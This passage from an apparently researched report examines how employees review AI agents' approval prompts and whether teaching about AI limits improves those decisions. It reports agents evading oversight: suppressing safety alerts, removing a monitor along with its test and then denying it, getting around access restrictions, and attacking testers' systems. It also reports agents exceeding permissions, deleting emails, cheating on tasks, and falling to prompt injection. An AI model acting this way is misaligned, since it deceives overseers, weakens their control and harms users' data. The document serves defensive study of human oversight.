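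The experiment closest to office work involved email. Kaspersky, a security company, describes a study by Sawyer and Hancock in which 33 students each handled 300 messages, some with malicious attachments. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of each student's messages, and students were worse at spotting them when they were rarer. Those in the 1% condition saw about three attacks each, so if the groups were equal in size, the result for that condition depends on roughly 33 attacks in total. The finding is consistent with the larger studies but can't show how big the effect would be in an office.

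Unlike an X-ray or a suitcase, an approval prompt usually shows one action, with no clutter to search, and a person who reads "delete all customer records" will probably understand it. The effect is likely to matter more when the problem is one detail among many, such as a single wrong address in a long list of recipients. In simple laboratory searches, people often realise just after answering that they have missed something, and they correct many of these mistakes if they can take back the answer. An employee often can't take back an approval, because the agent acts at once.

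Better agents could make this problem worse. If an agent improves until only one request in 10,000 is harmful, its user will have even less reason to expect trouble in the next prompt. Automated review raises the share of prompts that are harmful when it approves safe requests without asking the user, as in Yan's experiment, but lowers it when it blocks harmful requests itself. The net effect depends on the product and its settings.

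Telling people about the low-prevalence effect probably won't remove it. The researchers writing in Scientific American say that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this part of their behaviour, and that reminding themselves how important the rare target is does not work. The radiologists showed the effect even though they already knew why cancer matters.

### A run of good results lowers the guard

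Complacency means checking an automatic system too little because it has worked well so far. It is easy to confuse with habituation. A habituated employee has stopped looking closely at the prompt, while a complacent one believes the agent will be right. One could tell them apart by switching to an unfamiliar agent but keeping the dialog the same. A habituated employee would keep clicking, but one who had trusted the old agent should slow down. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's coding sessions fits either explanation.

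Checking a reliable system less often can be reasonable. People don't check every sum a calculator does. An employee is complacent only if they check less than they should, and how much they should check depends on how often the system fails and how serious a failure would be. Their own experience is a poor guide to how often it fails.

Suppose an employee has approved 300 actions without any trouble. If the actions are roughly independent, the employee can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 100 is harmful. But the rate could still be one in 2,000, in which case 86% of employees would get through 300 approvals without meeting a harmful request. Ruling out a rate of one in 2,000 with the same confidence would take about 6,000 approvals without trouble. Most employees will therefore have a clean record after 300 approvals, whether or not the agent is safe enough.

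The calculation also assumes that the employee would notice a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected reports of agents mishandling files. Where a report showed whether the affected user knew about the harm, the user had noticed immediately in 83% of cases, found out later in 10% and remained unaware in 8%. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because someone has to discover a problem before they can report it. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there.

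Good results in one task are also poor evidence of how an agent will do in another. Fifty correctly booked meetings are weak evidence that it will pick the right Dana from an address book that lists several, and no evidence of what it will do when asked to tidy a shared folder. But employees tend to form one opinion of a tool, and may carry their confidence over from easy tasks to hard ones.

Automation bias adds to complacency. An approval prompt presents a finished proposal, so the employee has to think of a reason to object, and the agent has usually done the only research available. In Anthropic's trial, analysts mostly went along with options that the agent favoured at random. They could do this without believing the agent was infallible, because the proposal looked reasonable and finding an alternative took work.

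Overtrust is a more promising target for teaching than habituation or rarity because it is at least partly a false belief. A course can describe failures across thousands of users, which no employee could learn about from their own experience. But months of approvals that turn out fine can then weaken what employees learned in an afternoon.

### Some prompts give the reader nothing to judge

Reading a prompt doesn't help when the command doesn't show what it will do, as with "python3 setup.py". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives another example, "cargo build", a routine command to build a program. If an attacker has altered an outside component the project uses, the command can secretly read the user's login key and change their system settings, yet the prompt looks the same as it would for a safe build.

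Other commands are readable, but only to someone with the right knowledge. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but on a command line a bare tilde stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that instead. In another report, misplaced quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive. An experienced programmer might have caught either mistake. A course could teach others to look for such mistakes, but it couldn't teach them to tell what "cargo build" will do just by reading the command.

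Length can also make a prompt hard to review. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a small program that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched the file for both words. It also included an option to turn off future prompts for that editing command. The change was harmless and exactly what the user wanted, but confirming this took more effort than making the edit by hand.

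Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, though people are more likely to report a disaster than a minor annoyance.

Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from the project behind Google's Chrome browser, describes the same problem with websites. It says, without giving figures, that people often decide sensibly about camera, microphone, location and notification requests, because they can see both why a site might want access and how it could abuse it, but that they do much worse with technical requests. For example, a site might ask to see which fonts are on a computer. Access to the fonts is useful for design, but the list can also help identify the person, which few people would guess from the prompt.

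By this standard, many office prompts are fairly good. An employee knows what can go wrong with an email to a customer or a $400 payment. Prompts to run a script, connect to a server or give an agent access to "workspace data" are more like the font request. An employee who sees many of these learns that reading them makes no difference, and may stop reading the clearer ones too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* similarly concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, though it bases this on an interpretation of users' reports rather than an experiment.

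### Interruptions, deadlines and other reviewers

Employees give agents tasks partly to free themselves for other work, and each approval prompt interrupts that work. Wang and colleagues point out that programmers have to switch repeatedly between reviewing the agent's actions and doing their own work. To judge a request properly, the employee has to recall what they asked for, work out what the agent has done since and decide whether the proposed step makes sense. Chromium makes a similar point about websites, where people have to weigh an unfamiliar risk in the middle of their main task.

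Approving is also the fastest way back to work. A refusal often means explaining what was wrong, waiting for another attempt and then reading another prompt, so even an employee who feels unsure may approve. A deadline increases the pressure. With three hours to deliver some work, one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues read nothing, despite presumably knowing that reading was safer.

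People may also relax because they think someone else is checking. An employee may assume that the software would have blocked anything dangerous, that the IT department has restricted the agent, or that a colleague will review the result. Each assumption may be true, but extra checks add less protection when people rely on each other to be careful. Suppose two colleagues would each catch 60% of harmful requests when working alone, and their mistakes are independent. If both stay that careful, together they catch 84%. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, which is less than either would catch alone.

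The experiments with agents provide little direct evidence of false assurance. It might explain why Yan's automated-review group blocked less overreach than people who approved every step, but the difference was small. If false assurance is a real problem, training could address it, because an employer can tell staff exactly what the software checks and what it leaves to them.

### What reading every prompt costs

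An employee can understand all the risks and still have a good reason not to read every approval prompt. Suppose reading a prompt takes 15 seconds, one request in 2,000 is harmful, and a person who reads every prompt catches half of the harmful requests. To stop one harmful action, that person has to read 4,000 prompts on average. This takes 16.7 hours, which costs $1,000 at $60 an hour.

In general, the cost of stopping one harmful action is *w* × *t* / (*p* × *c*), where *w* is the cost of the employee's time, *t* is the reading time per prompt, *p* is the share of requests that are harmful and *c* is the catch rate. The formula assumes that someone who doesn't read catches nothing. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

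| Harmful requests | Catch rate | Reading time per harm stopped | Cost at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 50% | 1.7 hours | $100 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 16.7 hours | $1,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 13.6% | 61 hours | about $3,700 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50% | 167 hours | $10,000 |

The 13.6% in the third row is the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, some of whom may not have read the prompt. None of the rows includes the cost of needless refusals. A reader who wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests would do so about 200 times in 4,000 prompts. If each refusal wastes two minutes, that adds $400.

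With the original figures, reading is worthwhile if the average harmful action costs more than $1,000. That would be true if the typical harm were a confidential file sent to a competitor, but not if it were a mistake that takes an hour to repair.

However, reading a prompt can be worthwhile for the employer but not for the employee. Suppose a harmful action costs the employer $20,000. Reading one prompt then takes 15 seconds, worth 25 cents, and saves the employer $5 on average. Now suppose the employee would bear only 1% of the damage, perhaps through an awkward meeting and a lost evening. Reading the prompt then saves the employee 5 cents on average. If the employee has a deadline and values those 15 seconds at the same 25 cents, it makes sense to skip reading the prompt.

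Employees and employers also see the risk on different scales. An employee who gets 50 prompts a day would spend 12.5 minutes a day reading them, receive a harmful request about once every 40 working days and stop one about once every 80. In most months, the reading would not stop any harmful requests. An employer with 100 such employees faces two or three harmful requests every working day.

Information alone cannot close this gap. A course can tell employees that a leaked file costs $20,000, but the employer still bears nearly all of that cost, while the employee loses the time spent reviewing the agent's actions. Changing incentives can affect behaviour. In experiments with warning dialogs, financial rewards reduced the number of warnings people wrongly dismissed.

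Employees can also spend less time reading by being selective. Suppose that 90% of the harmful requests are among the 10% of prompts that involve deleting, paying, publishing or sending something outside the company. Within that group, about one request in 220 is harmful, and stopping one costs about $111 in reading time instead of $1,000. An employee who read only those prompts would miss the other 10% of harmful requests, but would spend just over a minute a day reading instead of 12.5. Employees would need to recognise the important prompts at a glance, which takes knowledge that a course could provide, and keep noticing them after weeks of routine approvals.

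## Which limitations of agents matter when approving an action?

To pick out the approval prompts that deserve attention, an employee has to know how agents go wrong and what each failure looks like on screen. This takes little technical knowledge, because in most failures what the agent is about to do differs from what the person asked for. Some but not all of the 2026 incidents left signs that a reviewer could have seen.

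### Doing more than the task needs

An agent's permissions usually cover far more than any one task needs, so it can do more than it was asked to. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the entire account. That role would have let its holder read the bills, but also do almost anything else in the account. Automated review blocked the action because the role was much broader than the request.

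In a long session at the same company, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Automated review stopped this as well. In both cases the visible sign is scale, shown by a word such as "admin" or "all", or by a number much larger than the task seems to need.

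Sometimes the sign of a problem is that an action affects someone the instruction never mentioned. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agency calls this specification gaming, meaning that an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the person wanted. Its joint guidance gives the example of an agent that is meant to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

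Overreach that only reads information is easier to miss because it changes nothing. Yan distinguishes this data overreach from action overreach, and gives the example of an assistant that reads bank activity to help with a trip budget, which sounds helpful even though the task never required the data.

It is unclear how often overreach does serious damage. Anthropic re-graded coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Because these sessions were already flagged, the percentages don't measure how common such harm is across all sessions. Anthropic also didn't assign users to a review mode at random, so the mode may not explain the difference. Still, the 6.3% suggests that people let such actions through on real projects,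 either by approving them or through an allow rule.

### Stretching an instruction

Agents can also treat an instruction about one thing as permission for another. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes two examples from early October 2026 that OpenAI disclosed. A researcher asked an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from staff feedback in a Slack channel, and told it not to post anything in Slack while searching. Then the software that monitors OpenAI's agents for misbehaviour stalled.

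At first the agent treated the "no messages" rule as not applying to automatic safety alerts. A subagent (a second agent handling part of the work) agreed and warned against silencing them. But the main agent then ordered the alerts suppressed, and the subagent emptied their recipient lists. The monitor kept recording findings, but no human got an alert.

The other agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, had to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a subagent, it loosened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. Both agents then took the looser wording as permission to drop the monitor. They also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times'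 *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI said the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them".

A reviewer might notice this kind of failure because the action affects alerts, logs, tests or access rights when the task is about something else. An agent collecting feedback from a Slack channel has no reason to edit the list of people who receive security alerts. But the edit can be tiny, perhaps one deleted line among dozens of legitimate changes. Hand-offs between agents also make review harder, because a prompt may come from a subagent that received only a paraphrase of the employee's instruction. The employee should therefore compare the request with what they originally typed, not with the agent's summary.

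OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for either case. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to approve an action, since the request on the screen would look the same.

### Finding another way after a failure

When an action fails or a person refuses it, an agent often tries another way to reach the same goal. In one internal case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Automated review blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

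*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, describes a more extreme case. AISI gave a model a security exercise that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

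Agents are also useful partly because they persist. Anthropic intends Claude to look for another route when automated review blocks something, and says that Claude usually finds a safer one or asks the user. A second attempt therefore doesn't prove that something is wrong. A prompt deserves closer attention when it follows soon after an error or a refusal and has the same purpose but a new tool or destination. An employee who has just refused one version may consider the matter settled and pay less attention to the next. Explaining the refusal to the agent probably also helps, because a message saying only that an upload failed doesn't indicate that a public site is a worse destination than the company drive.

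### Why an agent's account of itself is weak evidence

Both OpenAI agents gave misleading reports. The Sol agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but left out the suppressed alerts. Astra reported that the work was finished and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked directly, it said it had not removed the monitor.

AISI tested whether asking a model is a reliable way to find out if it tried to break the rules. In its security exercises, models did not consistently acknowledge such attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that models wrote as they worked was also unreliable. It often did not mention the forbidden step, and in some cases the model considered whether the step was cheating and then took it anyway. These were hacking exercises, so the rates may not carry over to office work. AISI also acknowledges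 that some of the false answers may reflect real misunderstanding of the rules.

A misunderstanding would be enough to make an agent's explanation unreliable, because the same model produces both the action and the explanation from the same text. If the agent has misread "send the guest list" as "publish the guest list", its explanation will contain the same mistake, probably in confident and well-organised prose.

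An agent's reassuring explanation should count for little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, and the agent offers a plausible justification for 98% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones. After reading such a justification, the employee should put the chance of harm at about 0.92%, barely below the original 1%. Now suppose the employee instead checks the sharing settings of the file involved, which look right for 98% of harmless requests but only 5% of harmful ones. If the settings look right, the chance of harm falls to about 0.05%.

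The same reasoning applies within a single prompt. The recipient's address in an email preview is good evidence, because the software will send the email to that address. A sentence about why the email is necessary is only the agent's account. Tool names fall in between. Yan points out that many agents connect to tools from independent developers, and no central authority verifies whether a tool's name and description fully cover its effects.

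After an action has run, an employee can check what the agent did in the sent folder, the file's version history or the list of people with access. Asking the agent "Did you change anything else?" may give the employee a useful lead if the answer is yes, but a no is much less useful.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Agents read web pages, documents and emails that other people wrote, and the model receives this text alongside the user's instructions. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction in a page or email, hoping the agent will follow it. This is called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software.

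An agent can also follow the wrong instructions when nobody is attacking it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in an internal OpenAI test, a model improved the results on a public benchmark for training language models. The model was told to report the improvement only in Slack. Instead, it spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then followed the benchmark's public instructions and submitted its work to a public repository.

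A reviewer may notice that the agent has just read outside content and now asks to do something unrelated to the task, such as contact a new address, open a link or download a file. But a competent attacker will try to make the step look related. If an employee has asked the agent to pay this month's invoices, an approval prompt for one more invoice fits the task, and it may not show that the request came from an email. To catch this, the employee would need to recognise the supplier or look up the account number somewhere other than the email.

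This matters much more for some products than for others. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with automated review. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83% with Codex's automated review and 19.03% without it. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its review software soon after the test.

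### Telling an agent to ask first

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost hundreds of emails to OpenClaw, an agent she had connected to her inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

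Yue blames the size of the real inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets long, the agent's software condenses the earlier part into a summary, a process called compaction. Her instruction was in the earlier part, and the summary left it out, so the agent continued the task with no record of the condition she had set.

An instruction in the chat is text that influences what the model does next but can't block an action. With an enforced limit, separate software holds the delete command until a person clicks a button, whatever the model produces. Yue had only the instruction. Afterwards the agent apologised, promised that it would not happen again and said it had written the rule into its memory, but a rule in memory is also text that can't block a deletion.

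Instructions help, but they don't always work. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. Strict rules, with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest rules, and for four models the extra instructions sometimes increased cheating. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and says that training them specifically on this improved their behaviour.

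Limits enforced by software can fail too. Yan built software that applies rules such as "never delete" to an agent's tools, using a language model to work out what each tool does. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each type of action, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have covered. Enforced limits are still much safer than an instruction that can disappear from the agent's working text without warning.

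The agent deleted Yue's emails without showing an approval prompt, so careful reviewing could not have saved them. An employee needs to know whether the agent pauses for approval because of a product setting or only because of an instruction they typed. A successful trial run gives limited reassurance, since Yue's arrangement had worked in a trial for weeks.

### Five questions for one request

The signs described so far are too many to remember when busy, but five questions cover most of them: Did I ask for this? What will change? Where does it go? Who else is affected? Can it be undone?

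Suppose an events coordinator types "Send the caterer the guest list for Thursday." The agent finds a spreadsheet called "Guests, full list" and asks permission to let anyone with the link edit it and to email the link to the caterer's orders address. The coordinator knows that the spreadsheet includes phone numbers and medical notes.

| Question | What the coordinator can work out |
|---|---|
| Did I ask for this? | Partly. The caterer should get a list, but nobody asked for public access or editing. |
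| What will change? | The file's sharing settings, and possibly its contents if someone edits it. |
| Where does it go? | To the right address, but anyone who receives the link can open the file. |
| Who else is affected? | The guests, and colleagues who rely on the list. |
| Can it be undone? | The coordinator can turn off the link but cannot recall copies that people have made. |

The coordinator should refuse and ask the agent to send a copy with only names and meals. A reviewer who checked only the recipient would have approved, because the address was correct. The coordinator can find the problem by asking where the file goes, and can tell from the answers about guests and copies that refusing is worth the trouble.

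A "no" to the first question justifies a refusal only when one of the other answers is also bad, for instance when the unrequested step exposes someone's data or is hard to reverse. The airport call in Yan's experiment was unrequested but harmless. Anyone who refuses every unrequested step will have a high false refusal rate and may soon give up on the questions.

By asking these questions, a reviewer who understood the requests would also have spotted the problem in each of the three actions that Anthropic's software blocked. Asking "Where does it go?" would have revealed that the report was bound for a public site, and asking "Who else is affected?" would have revealed that the mass shutdown included other people's training jobs. Asking "Did I ask for this?" would have revealed the problem with the administrator role, but only if the reviewer knew that the role's name meant full control.

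Now suppose the agent makes the copy for the caterer and asks to email "Guests, caterer version" to the same address. The coordinator asked for exactly this. The email changes no settings, goes to the right place, and seems to affect only the caterer. It can't be undone, but a list of names and meals is harmless, so the coordinator approves.

However, the agent only hid the columns with phone numbers and medical notes in the copy instead of deleting them, so the caterer can bring them back with two clicks. All five questions seemed to have satisfactory answers, but the answer to "Who else is affected?" was wrong because the email exposed the guests' private details. The coordinator could not see this because the prompt showed only the file name. The coordinator could have opened the file and looked for hidden columns, but would have needed some reason to suspect them.

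Anthropic notes that the same push, a command that uploads code to a shared repository, can be routine if the repository is private or a leak if it is public. Its automated review therefore looks up the destination before the command runs. It also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

An employee can at least distinguish "no" from "I can't tell". If the prompt does not show where a file is going, the employee should find out before approving, or refuse if that would take too long. This rule would help with a push to an unnamed repository, but it would not have helped the coordinator, who did not know anything was missing.

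### Why this knowledge goes out of date

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of models that shows how much agents differ. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others from the same tracker, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

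| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates are averages over 25 test scenarios, so they don't measure the share of office tasks that go wrong. But the highest is almost 80 times the lowest, so no single statement about how often "AI agents" cheat would be useful to users of both models. The developer's name doesn't reliably predict the rate either, since the three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Resistance to planted instructions varies even more. In Gray Swan's test, the best model followed them within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and the worst 94.3%.

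Newer or more capable models are not reliably safer either. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more. Rates of misbehaviour can also fall quickly. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra also removed the monitor in October and denied it. A course could have correctly told employees that the new model behaved better on average, but this would not have helped the user in that incident.

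Outdated lessons can make employees too trusting or too suspicious. In OpenAI's benchmark test, earlier models had failed to get past the restrictions and given up on that part of the task. Someone who learned from those models that agents stop when they meet a restriction would have been unprepared for a later one that spent an hour looking for a way around it. A warning based on Gemini 3.8 Flash would make users of GPT-6.2 Astra more suspicious than the evidence justifies, and they would probably refuse more legitimate requests.

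An annual course can't keep up with changes to models and products. Gray Swan's tracker lists four new models dated between 12 and 18 November 2026. Vendors also change which actions require the user's approval, as Anthropic did when it made automated review the default, and employees may not know which model their software is currently using. Failure rates, model comparisons and descriptions of settings therefore belong in a short notice that someone updates whenever the product changes.

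The five questions should stay useful longer, because they concern the request and its consequences and don't depend on how the agent behaves. An email to the wrong client does the same damage whichever model wrote it. But if better models stop making crude mistakes, such as choosing an administrator role for a billing task, more of the remaining harmful requests may resemble the spreadsheet with hidden columns, and employees using the questions will then catch a smaller share of them.

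## Does teaching people about AI's limits change what they approve?

No published trial seems to have taught people how agents fail and then measured which approval prompts they refused. Anthropic and Yan measured refusals, but neither compared trained people with untrained ones.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends two kinds of training for people who oversee agents. Critical evaluation training covers which errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output and how to weigh an agent's claims against outside evidence. Self-monitoring training teaches people to notice when their attention is flagging. The second kind may be hard to put into practice. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues studied how 12 people used AI day to day and found that they could describe becoming less careful about checking its output but might not notice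 this as it happened.

Most of the available evidence comes from trials in which people received a lesson or a warning and then decided whether to follow a chatbot's advice. This resembles approving an agent's action in one important way, because the person has to find the fault in a plausible proposal. But participants are there to judge the advice, while an employee is usually busy with something else when an approval prompt appears. Bad advice is also far more common in the trials than harmful requests probably are at work.

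### Better judgement or more suspicion

Suppose a company runs a course on the dangers of agents, and the share of harmful requests its employees catch rises from 14% to 30%. They may have learned to recognise harmful requests, or they may be refusing more requests of every kind.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can separate the two. It assumes that every request looks suspicious to some degree, that harmful requests look more suspicious on average, and that a reviewer refuses any request above a personal threshold. Reviewers who lower their threshold catch more harmful requests but also refuse more legitimate ones. Reviewers who get better at seeing the difference can catch more without that cost. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the two kinds of request, as the reviewer perceives them:

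*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false refusal rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Someone who refuses harmful and legitimate requests equally often has a *d′* of 0, whether they refuse 5% of each or 95%. In Yan's experiment, the people who saw every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the required ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8.

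The next table uses invented figures for two courses.

| | Catch rate | False refusal rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 3% | 0.80 |
| After general warnings about AI | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| After learning to recognise harmful requests | 30% | 3% | 1.36 |

For the first row, *z* is −1.08 for 14% and −1.88 for 3%, a difference of 0.80. Both courses more than double the catch rate, but only the second makes employees better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. Untrained employees could catch 30% of harmful requests just by being stricter, and they would then refuse about 9% of legitimate ones, slightly fewer than employees who had been given the general warnings. In 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, employees given the general warnings would stop one or two more harmful actions than untrained employees, and about 69 more legitimate ones.

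By this test, scepticism is healthy if the catch rate rises and the false refusal rate doesn't rise enough to cancel the gain in *d′*. To tell a catch rate of 14% from one of 30% with reasonable confidence, a company would need about 100 harmful test requests for trained employees and another 100 for untrained ones, which is more than a quiz at the end of a course can supply.

### Lessons tested on right and wrong advice

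A few trials gave people both good and bad advice, so their results allow this comparison. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One was a lesson of about four minutes on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, and the other was a short general description. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, four of them wrong.

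Students who read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. If rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a catch, the group averages give a *d′* of about 0.37 with the lesson and 0.73 without it. A sample of 36 is too small to show that the lesson made students worse at telling good advice from bad, but there is no sign that it made them better.

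Taking longer over decisions didn't clearly help either. Students who did so accepted fewer wrong recommendations but rejected more correct ones. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, although some employees surely rush through compulsory courses too.

Half of the recommendations in this trial were wrong, so students had good reason to be suspicious. The same change in behaviour would be much harder to justify at work. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and the students' rates carried over, the lesson would lead people to refuse about 175 more legitimate requests and stop less than one additional harmful request.

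A longer workshop in a French school had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, they received a suggested question to ask the chatbot and could use it or write their own. Half the suggested questions left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils.

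Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the flawed questions, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They accepted 74.4% of the good ones, compared with 79.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they accepted a flawed question, they asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, about twice as often as the other pupils. A company would hope for roughly this pattern from a course, with clearly more flawed actions caught and little change in how many good ones are refused. However, *d′*, which measures how well pupils told good questions from flawed ones, was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, and that difference was not statistically significant.

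Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on the problems they noticed more than it helped them notice problems. That could matter for approval prompts too, since an employee may suspect a problem and still click "approve". But the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop also included practice in small groups, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the explanations.

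Telling people to be sceptical, without teaching them anything else, seems to do little. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had people classify images with AI advice that got worse partway through, and told some of them to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. According to TRR 318, their research centre at Paderborn University, the instruction hardly affected how people used the advice and tended to make their performance slightly worse. Participants noticed the errors without the instruction and trusted the advice less as it got worse.

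Older results are more encouraging. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied such lessons before ChatGPT existed. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a short text warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. They also cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Chiang and Yin's text named a specific condition under which the AI performs worse, which is closer to teaching people what a harmful request looks like than to giving them a general warning.

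The wider research on how people rely on AI advice is just as mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Various interventions made people better at this in seven studies, made them worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. Nearly all the studies used novices, so they are weak evidence about employees who know their work well.

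### The best evidence for warnings

Warnings have worked best against political persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two preregistered experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Each participant stated a view, talked to a chatbot instructed to change it, and then stated their view again. Some first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

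The warning, a paragraph that takes less than a minute to read, cut the shift in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In absolute terms, the reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations did not change people's views very much even without the warning. The effect was similar across housing policy and 15 other political topics, and across two chatbots. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no measurable difference.

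People who read the warning did not become significantly less trusting of AI in general. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was targeted, and it is evidence against the idea that people just turned against AI. But trust was self-reported in a questionnaire, and every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade rather than offer balanced information, so the experiments can't show whether the warning would also have made people dismiss good advice. In signal detection terms, Orchinik and Rand measured something like a catch rate but no false refusal rate, as Anthropic did in its test of dangerous commands. They call for research into making people more discerning instead of generally more sceptical.

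Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a more elaborate lesson, an online tutorial in which people played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose between responses to earn a reward. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them without giving a reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

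The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from a few percent to about 65%. It is also unclear how selective the effect was. Persuasion was less successful in all three situations, including the appeal for Save the Children, which few people would call harmful. Among those who paid, the tutorial group gave, on average, more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. That may reflect discernment, but the comparison includes only people the chatbot had persuaded, and the tutorial may have changed which people were persuaded.

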